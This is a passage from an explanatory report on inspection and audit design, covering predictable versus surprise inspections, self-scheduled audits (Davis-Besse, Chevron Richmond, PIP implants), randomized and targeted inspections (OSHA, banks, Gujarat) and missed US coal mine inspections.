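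*Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance* (Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao, 2023), a follow-up that extended the data to 2014, confirmed that mayors were less corrupt when they expected an audit report before an election. But corruption rose when neighbouring towns had such audits. When two thirds of a town's neighbours did, the increase was 10 per cent according to the paper's introduction but 30 per cent in its abstract. In either case, comparing audited towns with their neighbours would exaggerate how much audits reduce corruption overall.

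Mayors may learn more from an audit if they cannot predict the next one. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* argues that mayors in Brazil, where a lottery selects towns for audit, do not know how likely future audits are. Being audited may make them expect another and behave better in their next term. Mayors in Puerto Rico have less to learn because they already know the order in which towns are audited.

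Across the four settings, there is the most evidence that audited parties prepare for inspections they can predict and the least that they make lasting improvements, partly because only some of the studies could have detected lasting improvement.

| Setting | Slackening after a check | Preparation before a check | Lasting improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Probable; staffing falls after the last follow-up visit | Yes, over several months | Not tested |
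| Air monitoring | No sign of it | Yes, on the monitored day | None after monitoring ends |
| Restaurants | Not tested | Probable, within the day | Not tested |
| Puerto Rican municipalities | Possible; corruption is higher when the report comes after an election | Yes, during the term before an election | None by the next audit |

### The case for letting firms prepare

Regulators have practical reasons to make visits predictable. The firm can have its records ready and the right staff on duty, the regulator can plan its work easily, and the firm may fix problems before the inspector arrives.

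The nursing-home evidence weakens the argument about staff and records. Inspectors arrive without notice but stay for almost five days on average, and homes bring in extra staff once the inspection has begun. A long surprise inspection can therefore give the right people time to arrive. That would be harder in a two-hour visit to a firm where only one engineer understands the equipment.

Cost is a better reason to keep inspections predictable. Zou cites 1993 EPA figures showing that a particle monitor cost about $21,000 a year if it recorded every sixth day and $41,000 if it recorded daily. Random dates would need fewer readings than daily monitoring, but field staff would have to collect filters at short notice. A secret calendar drawn up in advance might leak, because local governments help run the system and also want their counties to pass. In Los Angeles, visiting each restaurant in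 a food court separately would take inspectors more time. Makofske suggests that the health benefits might justify this, but he did not calculate them.

Firms do improve when they expect an inspection, but the benefit fades once it is over. Patients survive more often in the weeks when nursing homes expect an inspection, and the air is cleaner on monitored days, but neither gain lasts. In the nursing-home simulations, a fully predictable date saved 115 fewer lives a year than the current system, because homes concentrated their effort in the last few weeks before the inspection.

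Preparing for an audit does more good when the results last or when the audit covers everything since the previous one. Replacing a worn valve before an inspection makes a plant safer for years, but a nursing home that brings in extra nurses can send them home afterwards. The Puerto Rican audits worked as well as they did, at least for one term, because they examined old contracts as well as current behaviour. Nursing-home regulators could copy part of this by judging homes on a full year of payroll records, which would give homes less reason to save their effort for the inspection.

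A regulator can also choose a random date and give short notice of it. The safe amount of notice depends on how quickly the audited party can change what inspectors will see. Nursing homes build their staffing over months, so a day's notice would probably make little difference to the care they gave over the previous year. Even an hour's notice might be too much for a restaurant.

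## What happens when the audited party sets or moves the date?

An audited party that chooses its own audit date has as much notice as it wants. It can also postpone the audit, which a firm that only predicts an inspector's visit cannot do. Some rules let firms choose the date, and some regulators allow it on request.

### Rules that hand over the choice

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, requires an organisation to audit itself "at planned intervals", which the organisation sets. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have similar freedom over when to audit their inventories, and frontier AI developers set some of their own reporting schedules.

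A US rule covering refineries and chemical plants sets a fixed interval for compliance audits but not for equipment inspections. The rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, aims to prevent catastrophic releases and limit their effects. Plants must follow manufacturers' recommendations and "good engineering practices" on how often to inspect equipment, and inspect more often if experience shows the need, according to the clause quoted in *Good Engineering Practices* (2011), a conference paper. They must also audit their compliance with the rule every three years, as Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Uncover Mechanical Integrity Issues* explains.

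Equipment wears at very different rates, which is a good reason not to inspect all of it at one fixed interval. For example, a pipe wall that is 0.20 inches thick, must stay above 0.10 inches and loses 0.01 inches a year has ten years left, so an inspection in five years looks safe. If the same wall lost 0.05 inches a year, it would have only two years left and need a much earlier check. A common interval makes more sense for a compliance audit, which examines procedures and records that every plant must have. But the plant arranges that audit itself, so the fixed interval does not make the audit independent.

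Engineers take much of their "good practice" from guidance published by industry bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute (API). How often a plant is inspected therefore depends on its own measurements and on what its industry has agreed to recommend.

### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

In spring 2001, inspections at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that broke could shoot out of the lid and let cooling water escape. That August, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), only two of the reactors judged highly susceptible had no plan to meet the deadline. One was FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor in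 Ohio.

The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for the refuelling shutdown it had already scheduled for 31 March 2002. NRC staff concluded in September that the plant did not meet four of the five safety principles they were applying, and later that it probably did not meet the fifth. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down. At the end of November, it told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it.

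The next day, FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, name an operator to start emergency cooling after an accident, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing". The agency later learned that the operator would also have to do his regular duties.

In March, FirstEnergy found three cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin lining that wasn't designed to hold pressure. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

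The delay lasted seven weeks, whereas the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. Inspecting on time would have revealed the cavity sooner but would not have prevented it. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown. If it would have lasted only 2 months, shutting down on FirstEnergy's original date would have left barely two weeks before it failed.

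The limited scope of earlier inspections did more damage than the delay. Staff looked at the lid through 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches, known as "mouse-holes". Long before FirstEnergy asked to postpone an inspection, it was putting off better access and cleaning. For more than a decade, it delayed a modification that would have given staff a better view, mainly because of the cost. Staff also left boric acid on the lid because the restart schedule gave them too little time to remove it.

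An event-based rule also failed. The NRC required operators to trace any unidentified leak of more than one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked at about a fortieth of that rate. There were other signs, such as boric acid that clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, but the NRC's inspectors at the plant did not recognise what they meant.

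The NRC also depended on the company for information. FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to win the delay (Justice Department, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). A jury later convicted a former manager, David Geisen, of concealing information and making false statements about past inspections (Justice Department, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*).

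FirstEnergy also supplied part of the risk estimate behind the decision. The NRC used some of the company's information to estimate the chance of a nozzle failure that let coolant escape, at about 1 in 50 a year. It multiplied this by FirstEnergy's own figure for the chance that such a leak would damage the core, about 1 in 370. This gave a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year, or roughly 1 in 137,000 over seven weeks if the risk was constant. That was still higher than the NRC generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the uncertainty made the estimate of questionable value. The calculation also covered only a broken nozzle and could not include a hole in the lid that nobody knew about.

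Whether the NRC was too concerned about FirstEnergy's costs remains disputed. Its inspector general concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to save the company money. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for the Commission that four of the inspector general's five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings and had taken a year to give its reasons in writing.

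An order described by NRC (2003) then required operators to examine the entire bare metal surface of the lid and to test every nozzle by non-visual methods. After operators asked for exceptions, NRC (2004) announced a revision that accepted examination of 95 per cent of the surface where supports blocked the view, unless there were deposits nearby. It also set these intervals for inspecting the lid. The last column converts them to months, using the usual 18 to 24 months between refuelling shutdowns.

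| Susceptibility of the lid | Longest interval | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| High | Every refuelling shutdown | 18–24 |
| Moderate | Every second refuelling shutdown | 36–48 |
| Low, or lid replaced | Every third refuelling shutdown or five years, whichever is sooner | 54–60 |

Operators still influence these dates because they schedule the shutdowns. The five-year limit restricts that influence for the low-risk group, where a plant that refuels every two years would otherwise wait six. The order, NRC (2004), was temporary. It ceases to apply at each plant once the operator adopts a permanent rule that the NRC revised in 2008.

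GAO reports that French regulators already required nozzle inspections at every refuelling shutdown, and more often once an inspection found signs of cracking. French operators began replacing lids because repeated inspections cost so much.

### The pipe that nobody checked again

On 6 August 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of oil vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All 19 survived, but about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment over the following weeks. In *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the failure to ten years of missed opportunities.

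Sulphur compounds in crude oil gradually thin steel pipes. Steel with little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more, and older pipes often contain a mixture of both. The 52-inch length that burst had very little silicon. Chevron had taken its regular measurements mostly on fittings with more silicon, which were thinning slowly.

Chevron itself decided when to inspect or replace the pipe. For each major maintenance shutdown, a planning group accepted or refused requests from staff, using criteria that managers had helped to write.

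| Date | What staff recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Replace the pipe with more resistant steel at the 2007 shutdown | Planners refused |
| 2006 | Fit experimental sensors to monitor the whole line | The unit's manager agreed, but the sensors covered only a small part of it and proved unreliable |
| 2009 | Inspect every component of high-risk lines, on the advice of Chevron's technical experts | Refinery staff ranked the line as high-risk but asked to replace it instead |
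| Before the 2011 shutdown | Replace the pipe | Planners refused |

The 2002 request followed an unscheduled check in which an inspector looked beyond the usual measuring points and found corrosion in the length of pipe that later burst. Chevron's guidelines treated this as an extra inspection, so the finding went into written notes instead of the database that planners used, and nobody inspected that length again.

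The planners refused the later requests because their data showed that the pipe would last until 2016. They wanted measurements to justify the work, but only a full inspection could have produced those measurements. Similarly, the NRC had decided at Davis-Besse that it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown, though only a shutdown could provide the proof.

Chevron also made delay easier by changing its thresholds. In 2007, planners could approve work needed to keep equipment running for ten years without further attention. By 2011, they looked only five years ahead. Measurements that year indicated that the pipe would become thinner than 0.14 inches, the threshold for an engineering review, before the next shutdown in 2016. Engineers lowered the threshold to 0.10 inches, based partly on a calculation for one small section, and the pipe no longer had to be replaced. For the hypothetical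 pipe described earlier, the same change would extend the time before a review from six years to ten.

Measuring the same fittings more often would not have helped, because Chevron was measuring the wrong ones. After the fire, it inspected all 4,600 vulnerable components in the unit and found four more that were corroding faster than their neighbours. A random sample of 100 components would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of including any of the four. But after the inspector found corrosion in 2002, Chevron had ten years in which a single follow-up might have prevented the fire.

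The inspectors and metallurgists involved in these decisions worked for Chevron, not for an outside auditor that might lose a client, and they had to persuade Chevron's managers to pay for the work. They could have appealed to the unit's manager after the planners refused to replace the pipe, but none did. No senior manager was responsible for seeing that the experts' advice was followed. CSB's *Status Change Summary* notes that Chevron had presented that advice to its refineries as a recommendation.

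API's guidance warned that some pipe components could corrode unusually fast but did not require operators to inspect every component. CSB's *Status Change Summary* says the board asked API to require operators to either inspect every component of a vulnerable line once or replace the line with more resistant steel. Operators would also have to keep monitoring any fast-corroding component until they replaced it. The board also urged Chevron to review systematically how its processes could damage its equipment. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) rated Chevron's response acceptable.

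### Implants and unannounced audits in Europe

In 2010, French regulators found that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling breast implants with a different silicone from the one it had declared. PIP held a European certificate, but its auditors had announced their visits, and a manufacturer needs little notice to switch back to the declared material for a day.

Three years later, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) called for unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every three years, while acknowledging that there was no established practice for them. Auditors were to come in pairs, at unpredictable times, and stay for at least a day. Visits were to be more frequent if the devices were high-risk or often defective, or if the auditors had specific reasons for suspicion.

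The recommendation does not name PIP, but it also covers a check suited to that kind of fraud. Where a manufacturer might switch raw materials, auditors should compare how much approved material it bought with how many products it finished. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 implants with 300 grams of silicone in each, which requires 3,000 kg. If its records show purchases of only 1,200 kg of the approved kind, at least 6,000 implants must contain something else. Auditors could discover this on an announced visit unless the firm had also falsified its records, so unannounced visits were only part of the remedy.

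The European Commission also tried to keep contracts from revealing audit dates. A foreign manufacturer would sign invitations with the dates left blank, so that auditors could get visas without telling it when they were coming. Manufacturers would also have to tell auditors when they would not be making the devices. This avoids wasted trips, but a dishonest firm could use it to prevent audits on certain dates.

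Auditors still depended on manufacturers for money, because the manufacturer chose the auditor and paid for the unannounced visits. Contracts were to let auditors withdraw if they could no longer visit a site unannounced, but an auditor who withdrew would lose the manufacturer's business.

The recommendation imposed no new legal duties, though it asked governments to consider, before authorising auditors, whether they were ready to make unannounced visits. BSI's *Enews* (2014) announced that the British certifier would begin these visits that April, every two years for high-risk devices and every three years for others. The 2017 EU regulation is binding, but its five-year limit guarantees a maker of high-risk devices only one unannounced visit in the time that BSI's schedule would have brought two or three.

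### The case for letting firms choose

Official investigators concentrate on failures and rarely write at such length about a refinery that postpones an inspection and then finds its pipes in good condition. These cases therefore cannot show how often harm follows when firms choose their own dates, or whether similar plants on fixed schedules do better. Constant official presence did not guarantee safety at Davis-Besse, which had NRC inspectors on site throughout.

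The Chevron case also provides some of the best evidence for discretion. The inspector found the corroded length in 2002 because he was free to look in places that the schedule did not cover. Chevron's experts wanted a more thorough inspection than industry guidance required. Outsiders would struggle to match what these insiders knew. GAO notes that nuclear operators typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, far more than NRC inspectors can follow up.

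Cost is another reason to give firms some choice. A full inspection of a reactor lid requires a shutdown, and inspecting during refuelling avoids a second shutdown. If the risk really is low, waiting a few weeks may be sensible.

A firm that wants to know about its problems may also inspect more than any regulator would require. Whether it does depends partly on what happens to the person who finds a problem. At Davis-Besse, staff did not always report faulty equipment, because whoever reported a fault often had to fix it. A regulator that punished a firm for every fault it found itself could discourage inspections in the same way.

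All of this supports letting a firm inspect early or inspect more than the rule requires, but it gives less support to letting the firm inspect late.

### Conditions for a delay

A firm that wants a delay should give its reasons in writing before the original date. For each important component, it should state when someone last examined it and how much of it they could see. At Richmond, an honest answer would have shown that nobody had checked the corroded length of pipe since 2002. Chevron's planners treated a lack of data as a reason to wait, but missing data should count in favor of inspecting.

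Each component that could fail separately should also have a maximum interval between checks that the firm cannot extend. Chevron could have met a five-year limit for the whole line by measuring the same few fittings while the dangerous section went unchecked for a decade.

FirstEnergy obtained the regulator's consent, so that consent is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used guidance meant for changes to operating licences. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance, but the NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient. The rule could instead keep the original date unless the regulator agrees in writing to change it.

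Suppose the chemical plant must inspect its filters by 1 November, and the manager asks for a delay until February. If the inspectorate is still waiting for evidence on 31 October, the plant shuts down and inspects. This gives the manager a reason to send complete evidence early. If such a rule had applied to Davis-Besse, the NRC would not have needed proof of a leak, and the reactor would have shut down on 31 December unless FirstEnergy had shown it was safe to continue.

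FirstEnergy might still have won its delay by lying, so the regulator also needs to see the original evidence. The indictment alleged that two defendants had given the NRC photographs whose captions falsely suggested good conditions for inspecting the lid. The NRC would have been harder to mislead if it had seen unedited video of the whole lid or if an independent specialist had visited.

Penalties for lying matter too. The Justice Department said that FirstEnergy's financial penalty reflected the revenue it had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. A penalty equal to the gain deters a firm only if the firm is certain to be caught. FirstEnergy also spent about $640 million on the long shutdown and restart, but the damaged lid caused that expense, and a company that believes its reactor is sound will not expect to pay it.

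## Do more frequent inspections work, and should inspectors choose where to go?

Postponing an inspection does harm only if the inspection would have done some good. That benefit is hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where someone has been hurt or has complained, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others even if inspections make them safer. Inspections can also look more effective than they are, because a year with unusually many accidents is often followed by a better one whether or not an inspector comes. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

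More reliable studies use inspections that depended on a lottery, or on a rule unrelated to how careful each firm was.

### Workplaces chosen by lottery

California's workplace safety agency selects some firms for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. According to a Department of Labor review of the same title, they measured how each group changed over time, so a lasting difference between the groups would not distort the result.

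Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and that their costs for workers' compensation, which covers treatment and lost wages, were 26 per cent lower. These figures imply that the average injury cost about 19 per cent less. Inspections may therefore have prevented serious injuries in particular, though a few very expensive claims can change an average substantially.

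Levine and his colleagues found that inspections had no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, though a study of this size could miss a small effect. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) notes that the sample consisted of firms with a single plant. The results may therefore not apply to a large company with its own safety department.

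The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator in the United States, ran a nationwide programme that targeted dangerous workplaces and chose some of them for inspection by lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9 per cent. A typical workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection.

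Both studies compare an inspection with no inspection, so they cannot show whether a second visit a year later would do as much good as the first. That question hardly arises for most American workplaces, because OSHA covers about 8 million and can visit less than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If that is a yearly figure, visiting every workplace once would take more than a century.

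### Banks examined more and less often

Research on American banks comes closer to measuring the effect of frequency. Supervisors examine a bank's loans, finances and management. Regulations set a minimum frequency for these examinations, which rises once a bank's assets pass a certain threshold.

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used this jump. If the threshold is $500 million, banks with $490 million and $510 million in assets are much alike, but examiners must visit the larger one more often. If banks just above the threshold perform better than those just below it, and there is no similar gap at other size limits, the extra examinations are a likely cause. The threshold also changed over the years, which let them separate its effect from other differences between larger and smaller banks.

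Sun (2014), in *Discussion of*, reported that more frequent examinations reduced loan losses and so raised banks' return on equity, the profit they earn on their owners' money. Sun noted that this is puzzling, because banks that could take less risk and earn more were not being run efficiently before the examiners came. One possible explanation is that examiners make managers face up to bad loans they would rather ignore.

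Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, objected that an earlier draft's title was too broad. He argued that the evidence came from small community banks and did not support general conclusions about large American banks or banks in other countries. The method compares banks close to the threshold, so it provides little evidence about a bank a thousand times larger.

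Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied the opposite change, a cut in supervision that the banks' condition had not caused. The affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions. Frequent examinations can therefore make failures less likely and less costly.

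Large banks may benefit from supervision too. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compared top-ranked banks, which receive more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that receive less. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Because the study matched banks instead of assigning attention at random, some other difference between them could explain part of the result. Supervisors can also pay more attention to a bank without visiting it more often, for example by sending a larger team.

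### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The workplace and bank studies suggest that more inspection generally helps. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found a much smaller benefit and also tested whether officials should choose which plants to visit.

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 industrial plants. Its rules required inspectors to visit medium-sized and large plants of the most polluting kinds every 90 days, and small ones once a year. The Board had too few staff and made only about half the required visits. Officers in charge of its regional offices decided where to send the inspectors.

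*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the Board, on 960 highly polluting plants. For two years, half of the plants received enough extra inspections to meet the required minimum. New teams made these extra visits, and each morning they received a list of plants drawn at random. The other half had only the Board's usual inspections.

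The Board treated reports from the new teams like any others. The same laboratories analysed the samples, and nobody told the officials who decided on penalties whether a report came from a plant in the group with extra inspections. At the end, independent surveyors, mostly from university engineering departments, visited 791 of the 960 plants; most of the rest had closed. They surveyed each plant and measured its pollution, with a promise that the Board would not use the results against anyone.

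An earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, gives these results.

| | Usual inspections only | Usual and random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants inspected less than once a year | 44% | 8% |
| Plants the Board found at more than 5 times a legal limit, first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants the Board found at more than 10 times a legal limit, first year | 12 | 10 |
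| Pollution readings within the limit in the final survey | 61% | about 65% |

Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose by only 3.6 percentage points, an increase that chance alone could produce about one time in eleven. Average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Most of the plants that improved had been just over the limit and so had the least pollution to cut.

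With the extra visits, inspectors found roughly twice as many plants over the limit, and the Board sent out many more citations. But the Board reserved its severe penalties, such as cutting off a plant's water and electricity, mainly for plants at more than five times the limit. The random visits turned up almost no additional such plants, apparently because the Board already knew about most of those it could catch.

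Plants may also have been slow to notice the change. Nobody told them that inspections would become more frequent, and in a survey, plants with extra visits recalled only 0.71 more inspections a year than the others did, though the actual difference was 1.84. Firms respond only to the risk they perceive, so an announced and permanent increase might have worked better.

### How chosen visits could achieve three times as much

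The experiment added inspections and also took away the officers' choice of where to make them. Its results alone cannot show whether the added inspections did little because the plants were chosen by lottery, or because extra inspections of any kind would have done little. Duflo and colleagues built a model to separate the two explanations.

The researchers began by estimating the penalties a plant could face after an inspection. The nearly 10,000 documents in the Board's files showed how often a high reading led to a warning, another visit or a closure. They did not show how much a closure cost the plant, so the researchers inferred this from what plants would pay to avoid one. New pollution-control equipment cost about $17,000. If a plant buys the equipment only to remove a one-in-three risk of closure, it must expect a closure to cost at least $51,000.

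Owning the equipment does not clean the air unless the plant runs and maintains it. In the model, a plant does so if

*c* < *I* × *D*,

where *c* is the yearly cost of running the equipment, *I* is the number of inspections the plant expects in a year, and *D* is how much less it expects to lose in penalties after each inspection if the equipment is running.

Suppose ten plants would each pay $6,000 a year to run their equipment, *D* is $3,000, and the inspectorate can make 15 visits a year. If every plant has the same chance of a visit, each expects 1.5 visits a year and would save $4,500 in penalties by running its equipment. That is less than the $6,000 cost, so no plant runs it. If the inspectorate instead visits five plants three times each, those five would each save $9,000, so all five run their equipment.

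Choosing the dirtiest five plants helps further. They have more pollution to cut, and they risk larger penalties at each visit because the Board punishes extreme pollution most often. But if inspectors concentrate too much on these plants, they may neglect slightly cleaner ones that could have cut their pollution cheaply.

In the model, the Board can see only some of the factors that determine a plant's pollution. The number of visits a plant receives rises with the part of its pollution that comes from those factors, along an S-shaped curve with a maximum of about ten a year. The table applies estimates from the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) to a plant in the Valsad region that received only the Board's usual inspections.

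| How polluting the plant seems to the Board, compared with similar plants | Expected inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 20% less | 0.4 |
| 11% less | 0.9 |
| The same | 1.9 |
| 12% more | 3.3 |
| 25% more | 5.1 |
| 40% more | 6.8 |

A plant that seems only a quarter dirtier than its peers is therefore likely to get more than twice as many inspections. Half of the plants in the sample get less than one inspection a year, while those the Board expects to be dirtiest may get ten.

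Duflo and colleagues used the model to simulate the same number of inspections with plants chosen by the Board and with plants chosen at random. In the simulation, the Board's choices produced three times as much abatement. The researchers think the extra inspections in the experiment achieved little mainly because they were badly targeted.

### Why the regulator's information was still poor

The model suggests that the Board does not know its plants well, even though it triples the effect of its inspections. If two plants look the same to the Board, one can easily be more than twice as dirty as the other. By the supplement's estimates, the Board sees less than 2 per cent of the variation in pollution that remains after allowing for the plants' regions and a few other known facts.

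Duflo and colleagues inferred how much the Board knew about plants' pollution by comparing pollution with inspections. The Board will visit a plant more often if it knows the plant is unusually dirty, but pollution it doesn't know about cannot affect the number of visits. Dirty plants received more inspections than clean ones with similar characteristics, but the link was weak, so the Board must have been unaware of most of the difference in pollution.

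Regulators with poor information can have good reason to concentrate their visits on a few plants. In simulations with 900 plants, a regulator that could see only 15 per cent of this hidden variation did best by pursuing the few plants with the worst signals, because it could not tell which of the others were worth a visit. When it could see 60 per cent, it did better by spreading its visits more widely, because it could then trust a moderately bad signal. Aggressive targeting therefore does not prove that a regulator is well informed. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

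The officers knew some things that were not in their files. Plants that the final survey found polluting at more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections over the next year than compliant plants did, although the Board never saw the survey's readings. The general link between hidden pollution and inspections was no weaker after controlling for the Board's own most recent readings. The officers may have heard complaints or noticed something on earlier visits, and a formula based on past readings would have missed that information.

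The threefold figure is less certain than the experimental results because it comes from a model that assumes the Board chooses plants to reduce pollution as much as possible. An officer could also choose a plant because its owner pays bribes, or avoid one because its owner has powerful friends. The 2014 paper acknowledges that payments to inspectors on every visit would distort its estimates in ways that are hard to predict.

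The simulation also compares the officers' choices with a lottery, which is easy to beat. A risk-based schedule that used each plant's size, industry and past readings would probably beat one too. The evidence that officers knew more than their files contained suggests their judgement would add something to such a schedule, but the threefold figure does not measure how much.

### Targeting by formula

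In the OSHA study, Johnson and colleagues used machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data, to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. They then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting those workplaces.

Selecting workplaces with the best formula would have prevented up to twice as many serious injuries, or nearly five per inspection instead of 2.4. It ranked workplaces by how many injuries an inspection would prevent, and the highest-ranked were not always the most dangerous. For example, if a sawmill is expected to have 40 serious injuries over five years and an inspection would prevent two of them, while a warehouse is expected to have 25 and an inspection would prevent five, the inspector should go to the warehouse.

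A simpler formula that chose the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many injuries as one based on the estimated benefit of each visit. A regulator without the data to estimate that benefit can therefore do well by inspecting the workplaces where it expects the most injuries.

These gains are also simulated. Inspections might have a different effect once firms learned how the formula worked, and a formula that relied on employer-reported injuries would give employers a reason to report fewer. The appendix to the study by Johnson and colleagues includes a test of whether results from the workplaces chosen by lottery apply to the others.

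Johnson and colleagues' results support a different kind of discretion from the one in the Gujarat study, where local officers chose plants using their own judgement. With a formula, the regulator makes one choice for the whole country and local inspectors have less freedom. This makes it harder for them to favour a friend, but also harder to act on rumours and complaints that no database contains. An inspectorate could use a formula for most of its visits and let local officers assign the rest.

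### Whose discretion does the evidence support?

This research covers officials choosing which firms to inspect, not firms choosing how often they are inspected. The reasoning behind the Gujarat model suggests that letting firms choose would work badly. Targeting works in that model because it sends inspectors to the plants with the most to hide, and those plants would choose few visits.

A second experiment in Gujarat, run at the same time, shows what can happen when the inspected party can influence its own checks. Some plants had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. According to the 2014 paper, these reports had long been inaccurate because the auditors had a conflict of interest. After a reform made auditors more accountable to the Board and less dependent on the plants, the auditors reported more truthfully and pollution fell by about 0.19 of a standard deviation. This effect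 was larger than that of the extra inspections, and the statistical evidence for it was stronger. The reform concerned the auditors' independence, not the dates of their audits, but a plant that could choose its dates would have a similar conflict of interest.

### What a minimum adds to targeting

In Gujarat, extra visits brought plants up to the legal minimum inspection frequency but barely changed their behaviour, which suggests that a minimum frequency does little to deter violations by itself. If the Board could add only one more inspection, the model implies that it should let the local officer choose the plant.

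But a regulator that visits only the places it suspects cannot find out about violations elsewhere. The Board rarely visited almost half of the plants that had only its usual inspections, although it knew little about how much any of them polluted. Random visits revealed many more plants over the limit. Most were minor violators by the Board's standards, but nobody could have been sure of that without visiting them.

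Random visits also improve later targeting. Because OSHA used a lottery, Johnson and colleagues could estimate how much good an inspection does at different kinds of workplace. If inspectors had gone only where they expected trouble, the researchers would have had no fair comparison for those workplaces and no information about the rest.

Collecting this information means giving up some pollution cuts, and we can estimate roughly how much from the Gujarat figures. If an inspectorate makes 100 visits a year, and each targeted visit cuts pollution by three tonnes while each random visit cuts it by one, then targeting every visit cuts 300 tonnes. Setting aside 20 visits for plants drawn at random cuts 260 tonnes, or 13 per cent less. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the inspectorate would give up its 20 least promising targeted visits.

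If the inspectorate oversees 100 plants and assigns those 20 visits by a fresh lottery every year, each plant has a one in five chance of a visit each year, and about a third of the plants will not have been drawn after five years. If it instead leaves out the plants it has already drawn until it has visited all the others, it reaches every plant within five years with the same number of visits. A plant drawn in the first year would then know that the lottery could not pick it again for some time, but it could still receive one of the other 80 visits on any day.

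## How unevenly are inspection frequencies applied in practice?

A lottery or a legal minimum protects a site only if inspectors make the visits. Official reviews in the United States and the United Kingdom have found many sites that inspectors visited late or never. Some were clustered in a few places, and others belonged to categories that regulators considered safe.

### Too few inspectors

In fiscal year 2006, inspectors missed at least one legally required inspection at 107 of the 731 underground coal mines in the United States, or 15 per cent. Roughly 7,500 miners worked at those 107 mines. Inspectors missed 147 inspections in all, about 6 per cent of those required. These figures come from *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations* (2007), by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog.

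Of the 147 missed inspections, 125 were in southern West Virginia. Inspectors there missed at least one inspection at 85 of 165 mines, compared with 22 of 566 mines in the rest of the country. Four of the 11 districts missed none.

The Department of Labor OIG blamed this partly on staffing. Between 2002 and 2006, the number of coal mine inspectors fell from 605 to 496, while the number of large coal-cutting machines, a rough measure of their workload, rose from 811 to 882. Investigations of three fatal accidents in 2006 also took inspectors away from routine work. The table compares staffing with missed inspections in seven of the districts.

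| District | Inspectors per 100 machines | Mines with at least one missed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Southern West Virginia | 44 | 52% |
| Eastern Kentucky | 51 | 3% |
| Western Kentucky | 52 | 0% |
| Illinois, Indiana and other Midwestern states | 52 | 32% |
| Central Kentucky, Tennessee and the Carolinas | 53 | 0% |
| Virginia | 57 | 0% |
| Most states west of the Mississippi | 78 | 14% |

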